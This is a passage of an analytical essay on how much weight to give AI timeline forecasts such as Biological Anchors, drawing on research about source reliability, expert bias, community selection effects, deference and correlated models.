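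If another member of the group also says "soon" and reached that forecast independently, the odds that AI is near grow by another factor of 1.5, raising the probability from 60 to 69 per cent. If the second forecaster is only repeating the first, the probability stays at 60 per cent.

### How people weigh a source and an argument

In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, the psychologists Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) tested whether people reason roughly in this way by giving 100 participants two stories. In one, three economists predict in turn that the British stock market will crash within six months. Participants had initially put the chance of a crash at 29 per cent on average. After the first economist's prediction, they thought a crash more likely but rated the economist as less reliable. That rating recovered as the other two economists agreed. In the other story,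 three biologists predict that Norway's salmon population will grow, which participants already thought likely. The biologists' ratings hardly changed, because they had only confirmed what participants expected.

Participants then learned that the experts had all studied at the same school and used the same models, and they lowered their ratings of the experts' reliability. Madsen and colleagues did not ask how an unreliable expert would answer, so they tested only the direction of these changes. But the direction is what matters for Biological Anchors. Its first reviewers came from much the same circle as its author, so their approval should count for less than that of the same number of strangers.

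Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, varied both the content of an argument and its source. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues in which, for example, somebody claims that a drug is safe because studies have found no side effects. The speaker cites either one study or fifty, and has read about them in the journal *Science* or in a junk email. Students found the claim more convincing when the source was better and when there were more studies, and ratings were especially high when both were true. Probability theory predicts this, because good evidence counts for more when its source is reliable.

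Their second experiment is closer to the case of a reader who examines a model. Before and after reading a recommendation from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email, 120 undergraduates said how strongly they believed an energy drink would give them energy. When the recommendation consisted of athletes' endorsements, the watchdog changed their minds significantly more than the email did. When it cited ingredients and test results, the source made no significant difference.

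Each version had only 20 readers, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the author on students who read a good argument. The source should still have mattered to these students because they couldn't check the test results, and anyone willing to invent an endorsement could also invent a laboratory test. An argument can seem not to depend on its author even when the reader is taking the author's word for its premises, and a timeline model with many numbers carries the same risk.

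Other experiments looked at attacks on the person behind a claim. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied the argument that an idea is bad because Hitler favoured it. They asked participants for the relevant probabilities in two experiments and supplied frequencies in a third, then used these to calculate how convincing the argument should be. Participants' own ratings came close to the calculated values. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, measured how much such attacks change people's beliefs. Their participants were very sensitive to whether an attack bore on the claim's truth, which is hard to explain if people treat every personal attack as a breach of the rules of debate.

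The Bayesian account has also had failures. Bovens and Hartmann used it to explain the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. They suggested that people who make this mistake may be judging how reliable their source is. *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* tested two predictions of this explanation and confirmed neither. People seem to take sources into account in a broadly sensible way, but not exactly as the theory predicts.

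### Screening off

One fact screens off another when someone who knows the first learns nothing more about the question from the second. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night. When the sprinkler is running, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

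Yudkowsky thinks that expert opinion is connected to the truth by a similar chain:

truth → arguments → expert belief

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. A layperson who knows only what the experts believe can infer that good arguments probably exist, and from this that the claim is probably true. But someone who has the arguments doesn't need to infer that they exist. In symbols:

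P(truth | arguments, expert belief) = P(truth | arguments)

The probability that the claim is true, given the arguments and the expert's belief, is the same as the probability given the arguments alone.

In Yudkowsky's example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. Anyone would believe the geologist more readily. If both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist has a minor advantage at best. But when one person offers a good argument and another a bad one, learning that they have the same credentials doesn't reduce the good argument's advantage.

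The leaning group's figures in the earlier example could arise as follows. Suppose the available evidence points to "soon" 80 per cent of the time when AI is near and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. The group always reports "soon" when the evidence points that way, but when the evidence points to "late", it still reports "soon" half the time. It therefore reports "soon" 90 per cent of the time when AI is near and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't.

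A reader who sees only the headline "soon" puts the chance that AI is near at 60 per cent. A reader who opens the group's report and sees the evidence raises that to 80 per cent if the evidence supports "soon" and lowers it to 20 per cent if it doesn't. The group's leaning no longer matters to this second reader, because it affected only how the group turned the evidence into a headline, which this reader isn't using. Likewise, once a reader has followed an argument, neither praise for its author's intelligence nor gossip about the author's friends should change their confidence much.

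Reading a model makes its author irrelevant only if the published argument includes everything that led the author to the conclusion and the reader is able to judge it. Yudkowsky says technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to a reader who can't judge them, and whether that reader should believe them depends largely on who is making them.

### What a reader can check

Timeline models meet these conditions in some places and not in others. The table divides up the main parts of Biological Anchors.

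| Part of the model | What a reader can check | What still depends on Cotra's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation of the date | Whether the published notebook and spreadsheet give the stated result | Nothing |
| Price of computation | Past prices | How long prices will go on falling, and how fast |
| Spending on training runs | Past budgets | Whether budgets will keep doubling until they reach 1 per cent of GDP |
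| Computation needed for training | How existing networks' need for data grows with their size | Whether the pattern holds at the scale of the brain, and how long the effective horizon is |
| Weights on the anchors | Whether they add up | Almost everything else about them |

Cotra's background is irrelevant to the first row, but most of the other rows mix recorded facts with judgment. The past price of computation is recorded, but any figure for the 2040s is an extrapolation, and someone had to decide how far to trust the trend.

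A reader who can't check a judgement parameter can still find out how much the forecast depends on it. In the simplified calculation with the genome anchor, cheaper computation, better algorithms and larger budgets together multiplied what a project could afford by about two and a half each year. At that rate, a training run that needs ten times as much computation becomes affordable about two and a half years later, or about four years later once spending has reached its ceiling. The median for the long-horizon anchor is 100,000 times the median for the short-horizon anchor, so their dates are roughly 13 to 20 years apart. Nobody can look up whether a transformative model would learn what it needs from feedback within minutes or only from feedback over years. A reader who adopts Cotra's weights is trusting her opinion on that question, which can move the forecast by more than a decade.

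Some philosophers think that such opinions deserve very little trust even when they come from experts. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi collects evidence that experts have much the same biases as novices. Trained police drivers overrate their own skill as other people do, the wording of a choice sways physicians as well as patients, and experienced programmers tend to run tests that confirm their beliefs about their software. He had argued earlier that experts' judgements on uncertain questions are often no more accurate than those of novices. He concludes that nobody has justified the usual assumption that an expert's judgement is evidence.

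This goes further than his evidence supports. A judgement can be biased and still carry information, as the leaning group's "soon" does when it moves a reader from 50 per cent to 60. Mizrahi says he wouldn't trust a watch that was right 55 per cent of the time. But a source that is right 55 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions is slightly better than a coin toss, and someone with nothing else to go on should use it. A reader who replaces Cotra's weights with their own is also swapping an expert's judgement for a novice's, which on Mizrahi's evidence is no less biased. It makes more sense to try a range of weights and see how much the date changes.

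### Reasons that nobody wrote down

The economist Robin Hanson objected, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, that only a few technical fields have full arguments and an audience able to follow them, and that people in those fields rarely bother to set the arguments out. He added that even when experts seem to give their reasons, these are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

Yudkowsky agreed, and made some of the same concessions in his essay. A good authority is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and hearing the evidence for it doesn't make up for a reader's ignorance of the rest. Judging a single step in an argument may also take intuition that comes only with decades of experience. He would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent much of his career on the subject, than if it came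 from himself. But the advantage is small. He wrote that "algebra trumps authority", which is why he had been able to find a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

He still thought people usually defer too much when they could partly judge an argument themselves. He made an exception for global warming, where he thought there was so much evidence that people would do even worse by trying to check it themselves than by trying to choose an authority. In 2024, a reader replied that many people now defer too little. In that reader's experience, popular cranks beat experts in debates because audiences wrongly think they understand all the technical arguments.

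Hanson's objection is right about the judgement parameters, but it doesn't clearly favour the models' defenders. If Cotra had reasons for her weights that she couldn't put into words, some may have been good, such as a feel for the subject gained over months of work. But an expectation picked up from friends is also hard to put into words, and it would affect the weights in the same way. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell the two apart, so the author's experience and social circle both become relevant again.

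### Whether a judgement replaces its evidence

In Yudkowsky's account, arguments make opinions redundant. Weatherson's *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* examines the opposite idea, that people's judgements make the evidence behind them redundant. The idea has some appeal because a sensible person's conclusion is itself evidence, which is why people ask for second opinions. But a person who counted both the evidence and their own verdict on it would be counting the same thing twice, so perhaps only the verdict should count.

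If that were right, people would still have to consider origins after reading a model. A reader who finished Cotra's report and found it convincing would be left with only one piece of evidence, that a person like them had found it convincing. Whether that evidence was worth anything would depend on what kind of person they were.

Weatherson rejects the idea, and one of his arguments uses a story about a doctor called Helen. She has been on duty for 12 hours, and doctors in the story tend to become too cautious after that long. She thinks a drug would probably help a patient in discomfort, but it would do harm if the symptoms had certain other causes, which tests could rule out. If her judgement replaced the medical evidence, she would reason that "probably" from an overcautious doctor means "almost certainly", and give the drug without the tests. Weatherson thinks this would be terrible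 medicine, because the symptoms are still evidence of a possible danger.

The story isn't decisive, because he accepts elsewhere in the paper that a doctor may need to act more cautiously than her beliefs alone would suggest. Someone could therefore say that Helen should become more confident in the drug and order the tests anyway.

His other argument is harder to answer. If a judgement replaces the evidence behind it, the person must judge the question again on the basis of that judgement. The new judgement then replaces the old one, a third replaces the second, and the person never has any evidence left to rely on. This might do no harm if every judgement in the series were the same, but Weatherson gives an example in which they differ. A baseball fan knows that he is slightly overconfident, so if he is 80 per cent sure that the home team will win, he should come down to 78. But if his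 judgements are all he has to go on, 78 per cent is also overconfident, and he should come down to 76. He can't stop until he reaches 50 per cent, even if the home team is obviously stronger. A sensible fan corrects himself once and continues to take the strength of the teams into account.

A reader of Biological Anchors can likewise keep the price data as evidence after learning that people like them are easily persuaded. But there is so little evidence for the weights that a reader whose judgement is suspect has little else to rely on when assessing them.

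### Readers who share the author's bias

A reader may understand every step of a model and still be a poor judge of it. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, describes a hospital doctor who has worked out a patient's dose and then remembers that he has been awake for 27 hours. He can't dismiss the worry about his tiredness by noting that the patient's chart supports that dose, because tiredness may have impaired his reading of the chart. Christensen concludes that people should assess the reliability of their thinking without relying on that same thinking, which he calls an independence requirement.

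The requirement applies directly to members of the communities that produced the timeline models. A member may wonder whether shared expectations have made them too generous to Cotra's weights. They can't settle this by rereading the report and finding the weights reasonable, because someone with those expectations would find them reasonable whether or not they were.

Suppose two friends add up the same short column of numbers. One has checked her answer of 17 several times, on paper and with a calculator, when the other says the answer is 13. She should remain confident, and Christensen gives a reason that doesn't depend on her sum being correct. People who check easy sums that carefully almost never get different answers, so one of the friends is probably joking, confused or careless, and she knows that she isn't. On this account the case meets the requirement, which can seem too strict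 if we take her reason to be simply that the answer is 17.

He tests this answer on a multiple-choice exam that contains decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. A candidate is about to choose C, spots what looks like a trap and chooses A. Her friend chooses C. It seems fair for her to conclude that the friend fell into the trap. Now suppose that half the traps are double traps, in which the correct answer looks like a decoy, and that in past disagreements of this kind the friend has been right as often as she has. She could do the same mathematics, but she could no longer dismiss her friend's answer. Her confidence on the ordinary exam was therefore reasonable because she is usually right there when she thinks she has spotted a trap, not because of the mathematics itself.

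People who argue about AI often feel that they have seen through the other side's mistake. On Christensen's account, they should trust that feeling only as far as it has been accurate on similar questions. This applies both to a sceptic who thinks Cotra's admirers have been fooled by exponents and to an admirer who thinks the sceptic can't imagine anything new.

Christensen allows that rechecking one's reasoning provides some further evidence that it was sound. The amount depends on the kind of error. Someone who misplaced a zero in Cotra's spreadsheet would probably notice on a second reading, since people rarely make the same slip twice. But readers who lean towards early dates will do so again, so rereading does little to correct that bias.

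The two philosophers disagree about what the tired doctor should believe. Weatherson thinks that if the dose is correct, the doctor may go on believing so, though perhaps he shouldn't believe that this belief is justified. Christensen thinks the doctor should be less sure of the dose. But both would want someone to check the dose before the patient receives the drug. A civil servant who has read Biological Anchors and found it convincing could likewise ask somebody with different expectations to look at the weights before a budget depends on them.

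### Beliefs that members owe to their community

Many people who expect transformative AI within a few decades would probably expect something else if they had spent their early twenties reading different websites. Philosophers call such a cause an irrelevant influence, because the websites a person read have no bearing on when AI will arrive. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a well-known example. He noticed that philosophers of his generation who had trained at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those who had trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen had gone to Oxford and accepted it, and it bothered him that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

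Weatherson discusses an argument by the philosopher Roger White that shows why this might be worrying. White imagines a pill that gives whoever takes it a belief about some question, with an even chance that the belief is true. He argues that if the same evidence could lead one rational person to believe a claim and another to deny it, someone who weighed that evidence carefully would be no more likely to be right than someone who took the pill. White concludes that evidence never permits both answers. But a member who thinks that equally rational outsiders get much later dates from the same evidence may start to feel like the person who took the pill.

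Weatherson thinks the comparison is poor because the person who took the pill has no reasons for the belief, while the person who weighed the evidence can defend it, connect it to other things they know and say what would make them give it up. For a timeline model, how well the comparison fits depends on the input. A member who relies on falling prices can do all three, but one who is asked why the evolution anchor should get 10 per cent will soon run out of reasons and is somewhat closer to the person who took the pill.

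The philosopher Katia Vavova holds, more generally, that people who discover an irrelevant influence on their beliefs should lose confidence only to the extent that it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. They needn't lose confidence merely because they can't prove their reliability from scratch, since nobody can do that for all their beliefs at once.

On this view, members have no reason to give up a belief simply because they got it from their community. Someone who learned about scaling laws on LessWrong would have missed them if they had read something else, but that doesn't make the laws less accurate. The community may have passed on good evidence along with its expectations, and only the expectations are suspect.

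A member could test how much the expectations matter by giving Cotra's written reasons to people outside the community and asking them to set the weights, without telling them which date the weights would produce. If the outsiders gave the short-horizon anchor far less weight than members do, that would be independent evidence that the written reasons don't explain the community's numbers.

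## How a community's expectations can enter a model

A community's expectations can enter a timeline model at several points, and different evidence would reveal them at each point. People first decide whether to work on timelines. Those who do must choose a question, a structure for the model, and values for the inputs that no data determine. Funders and readers then decide what happens to the result.

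### Who works on timelines

The fullest argument about selection among forecasters is *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research project with close ties to the communities in dispute. The argument assumes that people's views on when human-level AI will arrive depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, so AI researchers will tend to give earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random. The same selection happens within the field, because researchers who think AGI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it.

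A group of optimists skews the overall results only if it supplies more than its share of the forecasts. AI Impacts found that 80 per cent of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those at AGI researchers. It also used the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of public predictions. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute. Of the predictions made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else.

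AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* converts each statement into the first year in which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. The medians for statements since 2000 differ widely between groups.

| Group | Median year |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Others | 2101 |

AGI researchers' forecasts were about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. The gap was only about five years between the most optimistic members of each group, and at least sixty between the least optimistic.

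AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection bias and thinks that most of the bias lies in the smaller group. If one AI researcher in ten works on AGI, and these researchers' average date is 20 years earlier than the others', the average for all researchers is 18 years later than the AGI researchers' date and 2 years earlier than the others'. If that overall average is unbiased, the AGI researchers are 18 years too early and the others 2 years too late. AI Impacts concludes that collections of forecasts dominated by groups like the AGI researchers are probably too early by something like decades.

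It also warns that expertise could explain the gap, since AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know something that other researchers don't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defends surveying AI researchers on similar grounds, because people familiar with a technology and its past are well placed to make educated guesses about its future. The samples behind the gap are also tiny, and the predictions span at least 12 years, so some of the difference may come from when people made them. A survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute seemed to show little difference between computer scientists and other academics, though AI Impacts did not investigate it in detail.

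Separating selection from expertise requires knowing what people believed before they joined the field. If students who later work on AGI already expect it sooner than their classmates do, the difference is due to selection. If their forecasts change only after they join, they may have learned something, or they may have adopted their new colleagues' opinions.

Adding 20 years to every enthusiast's date would be a rash way to correct for this bias. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The median AGI researcher in the older data had also named 2033. Adding 20 years would move that date to 2053, much further from the current Metaculus forecast, though Metaculus sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI and its forecasters may also be wrong.

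Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found a similar split on a different question in an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked how likely superintelligence would be within 30 years of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 90 per cent among people from AGI conferences and 50 per cent among the hundred most-cited AI authors.

Recent surveys show much smaller differences between professions. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. The institute compared each pair of groups on each question about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20, and the other 12 are weak evidence of real differences because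 the same people answered many questions, which means the comparisons are not independent. The institute found no sign that economists were especially sceptical or that people in the AI industry were especially optimistic.

The general public expected less progress than the expert panel on 71 per cent of the forecasts, which selection and expertise could explain equally well. A better comparison is with superforecasters, who qualified through their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and not through an interest in AI. In 2025 they were statistically indistinguishable from the experts on 69 per cent of forecasts and expected less progress on most of the others. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 the superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts on two prominent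 questions. Their median year for a demanding kind of AGI was 2047, against 2050 for the experts, in both cases assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists. They expected AI to succeed by 2028 at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the experts expected this by 2030. If selection had made the experts' dates decades too early, the superforecasters should have given much later dates, unless they had absorbed the same expectations by reading the same material.

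*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. The survey covered economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year.

Both surveys sort people by profession, so they do not settle whether effective altruists and rationalists lean towards early dates. The panel's 119 policy researchers, for example, include people from Epoch AI and from the Brookings Institution. An effective altruist and a sceptic with the same kind of job belong to the same group. A direct test would compare members of these communities with non-members who do similar work.

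AI Impacts argues that selection biases a forecast only to the extent that the forecast rests on personal judgement rather than on an explicit procedure that others can verify to be free of the bias. In Cotra's Biological Anchors, this exempts the recorded prices but not the weights. However, an author's expectations can still shape the design of an entirely explicit procedure.

### Which questions and structures people consider

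The choice of question can affect a forecast date more than the choice of respondents. In Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is more than three times the gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the time an economy takes to adopt a technology. They also report that different wordings of the same definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

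Cotra asked when a project could afford enough computation, a question that comes naturally to someone who already thinks computation is the main obstacle. A researcher who thought the field lacked some basic idea might have studied how often such ideas turn up, and a historian might have started with how long electricity took to change factories. Readers can change the 10 per cent probability Cotra reserved for all her anchors being too low, but they won't learn from this what a historian's model would have predicted.

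A model's omissions don't always favour what its author's community expects. Cotra's model left out a feedback loop that Davidson later added, and adding it brought the median date forward. If the people around Cotra wanted early dates, the omission worked against that preference.

The design of a survey can also carry expectations. Karger and colleagues asked people to choose among three scenarios for 2030. In the one labelled "slow", AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less still had to choose "slow", and the other options may have made their view seem extreme. One critic made this objection to similar scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The objection is to the choice of options, so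 it would apply even if the fastest scenario came true. The software part of the "slow" scenario does look less ambitious now, since METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that one model could complete tasks of about three hours with 80 per cent success.

The same question had another problem. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then reported their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A forecaster might be fairly sure that progress will be slow and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

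Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has worked with effective altruists, wrote a sceptical essay about existential risk from AI in January 2023. He argued that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about AGI, and that no community has put the same effort into the opposing case. If a newcomer finds ten good arguments on one side and two on the other, the difference may mainly reflect how long each side has spent looking for them.

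Even after reading the arguments for an early AI date, a reader may need to know where they came from. Suppose able people search for ten years and find ten plausible arguments. All ten might be honest, and each on its own might raise the probability of an early date a little. But if such a search would turn up about ten plausible arguments whether or not AI is near, finding ten is almost no evidence. To correct for this, the reader needs to know who searched and for how long.

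One reply to Sempere is that universities already do much of the missing work. Researchers earn credit for showing what AI systems can't do, for instance by finding tasks on which larger models perform worse. On this view, only their hours and incentives matter, so they don't need a shared movement or forum. This is a fair answer about the weaknesses of current systems, but it is less convincing about dates. A paper that shows a model failing at a task rarely estimates how long the failure will last, and somebody would still have to combine many such papers into a forecast.

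The other reply is that funders and sceptics are selected too. Funders tend to be competent generalists who like economic arguments, so they may give too little weight to detailed technical reasons for expecting AI soon. The commenter who made this reply gives the economist Bryan Caplan as an extreme example. People who think AGI is a fantasy seldom spend years writing about it, and those who do are probably unusual in other ways. A reader therefore can't assume that correcting for selection means moving to a later date. But the two biases would cancel out only by luck, and Sempere's point about the unequal supply of arguments holds even if sceptics are as biased as believers.

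The best evidence would come from teams with different expectations who answered the same question without seeing each other's models. If sceptical economists and LessWrong members both built their models around computation, its central place in Cotra's model would look less like one community's habit. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology for a similar reason.

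### Where authors set judgement parameters

Expectations can shape a forecast even when its author tries hard to be fair. Suppose an author's model first gives 2100. She thinks this is far too late, so she checks her inputs and corrects two mistakes. If the model had first given 2045, which seems reasonable to her, she might not have checked. Each correction improves the model, but she is more likely to catch mistakes that make the date late than mistakes that make it early.

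Small choices about a model's inputs add up if they all lean the same way. In the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, the amount of computation a project can afford grows about two and a half times a year. If an author sets four inputs too favourably by a factor of three each, a modest error when some estimates span many powers of ten, the requirement becomes 81 times too easy to meet and the date moves forward by about five years. If the four errors were in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical effect would be about two and a half years.

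Dated versions of the model's spreadsheet would show whether the author's corrections mostly moved the result towards what she had expected, and whether she stopped checking once it got there. An author can avoid this by settling on the inputs and writing down the reasons for them before calculating a date. Someone else could also recheck the inputs that nobody questioned, since convenient mistakes are likely to survive there.

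The little that is public about Biological Anchors doesn't suggest a push towards early dates. Cotra's adjustment to the lifetime anchor and the model's worst error, in the rate of algorithmic progress, both made the date later, but these are only two of many inputs. Researchers in other fields have measured how far prior views shift results, and their measurements are a better guide to the possible size of the effect than guesses about Cotra's motives.

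### What gets published, funded and repeated

People who volunteer their predictions are not typical of their own profession. In AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, people who made public predictions expected AI sooner than people surveyed more randomly. The same is true of some of today's most prominent forecasters. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent by 2030. Amodei also has a company to promote, but newspaper readers are more likely to have heard his forecast than the panel's.

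Funding can also make early dates look more widely accepted than they are, even without bias. One contributor to *Broad Timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. Apart from these probabilities, the contributor favours concentrating on the shorter timelines because they are riskier and because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. A funder who agreed might sensibly spend most of its money on scenarios it thought unlikely. Readers who saw many reports about the next few years could then easily conclude that the funder considered early dates probable, when it had paid for the reports because it considered those scenarios urgent.

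The study by Karger and colleagues is a useful check on cruder suspicions about funding. Open Philanthropy paid for it, yet the result goes against the funder's apparent leaning towards the view that economic transformation is imminent. The economists in the study expected growth of only about 3.5 per cent a year, which the American economy has managed before, even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Such a result deserves some extra weight, as does a forecast of late arrival from forecasters who lean towards early arrival. The study can't show what happened to studies that Open Philanthropy turned down or that researchers abandoned. Finding out would require a list of proposals and unfinished projects as well as publications.

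Repetition is easier to study because people can say where they got their views. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that few of the people who quoted dates to one another had worked them out themselves. They might be treating each other's views as independent when all their information came from the same ten or so people. This would make them overconfident and lead groups of friends to settle on similar dates for no good reason.

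Clarke published the post with a survey that asked people whom they deferred to, and 91 people answered. The two most common answers were "myself" and Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Anyone could take part, so the result may not represent the forum's users, let alone everyone who thinks about timelines. The answer "myself" is also ambiguous. One person who discussed the results said that dates from Cotra and from Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, had influenced even views that felt independent.

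A commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that even when somebody gives technical reasons for a date, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when they have really just trusted the speaker. The speaker may also not know the counterarguments or may not mention them. Another commenter described the opposite habit, in which the community rejects a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus so firmly that his doubts make members more confident that AGI is near.

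A third commenter remembered asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI was about to reach a certain milestone. They said that clever people they trusted were saying so. The commenter asked a couple of those clever people, who had heard it from other clever people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The dozen or more opinions therefore amounted to little more than one independent opinion. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, and so did the people who repeated him. But they had added almost nothing to his evidence, and they would all have been wrong if he had been.

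Warnings about bias spread in the same way. Sarma and colleagues caution that expert surveys may include too many optimists, but they cite AI Impacts' page on selection for this, so the two sources don't provide independent arguments.

As a remedy, Clarke proposed that people say how they reached their dates. A listener could take "My median is 2040" for an independent estimate, but could better judge how much of it was the speaker's own if she added, "I put my own numbers into Cotra's model for half an hour."

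### How much agreement among models is worth

When several models from one community give similar dates, the agreement is less impressive than the number of models suggests. A standard formula shows by how much. Suppose there are n estimates with equally large typical errors, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The correlation is 0 if one model's error says nothing about another's and 1 if they always err together. The average of the n estimates is then about as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

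n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Variance is the typical error squared. If each estimate has variance v, the average of n correlated estimates has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Here that limit is about 1.7.

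| Correlation between errors | Worth of five models | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If each model's date is typically wrong by 10 years, averaging five models with independent errors would cut the typical error to about 4.5 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five would cut it only to 8.2 years, and averaging a thousand would still leave 7.7. Combining the five correlated models, in the best proportions, with one equally accurate outside model whose errors are independent of theirs would cut it to about 6.4 years.

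The formula assumes that all the models are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation and that the reader takes a simple average. It also assumes that the models are not known to err in a particular direction. If a shared habit makes all their dates ten years too early, the average will be ten years too early as well, and the reader has to correct for that separately. The formula also fits dates poorly, since a timeline model produces a whole distribution and usually leaves some chance that transformative AI never arrives.

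Nobody has measured r for timeline models, so 0.6 is only an illustration. Measuring it would take many cases where several models made forecasts and the outcome is known, but these models mostly predict one event that is still disputed or in the future. How closely their dates agree doesn't reveal r either, because five dates within three years of each other could come from five accurate models or from five models with the same mistake.

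Timeline models can share errors when one builds on another. Davidson built on Cotra's work, so a mistake in her model could also appear in his. Similarly, a reader who puts new numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet keeps its structure, including any mistakes in it. Shared data is less of a worry when it is accurate, as with a correct record of chip prices, because it gives the models no error in common. A shared guess about the effective horizon length is much more likely to do so.

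Sarma and colleagues find it significant that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-centric models, which they call independent methods, have all moved towards earlier dates. These methods are more varied than five versions of Biological Anchors would be. But people who forecast on Metaculus can read Cotra, and the researchers who answer surveys saw the same new AI systems as everyone else. If those systems were good evidence that AI is closer, the shift to earlier dates was justified in all three cases. It was still based largely on the same evidence, so the agreement shouldn't count as three separate findings.

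## How far researchers' prior views shift results in other fields

In 2018, three social scientists invited colleagues to use the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke et al., 2022) reports that 73 teams took part and that their results ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Before anyone worked with the data, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, so the researchers' prior views can be compared with their later findings.

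### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 158 researchers in 71 teams. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then extended it as it saw fit. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, each estimating the change in support for social programmes, in percentage points, when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. A tenth of the estimates were below −7.1 and a tenth were above 5.2.

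On a scale from 0 (tougher immigration laws) to 6 (relaxed laws), nearly half the researchers chose 5 or 6 and fewer than 8 per cent chose 1 or 2. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if at least one chose 1 or 2.

| Team type | Teams | Average estimate (points) | Adjusted difference from moderates (points) | Average referee score |
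|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −1.9 | −5.7 | 0.03 |

The raw gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams is 3.3 points. It grows to about 8.5 when the regression controls for the teams' academic disciplines, statistical skill, experience and size, and nearly all of the increase comes from controlling for discipline.

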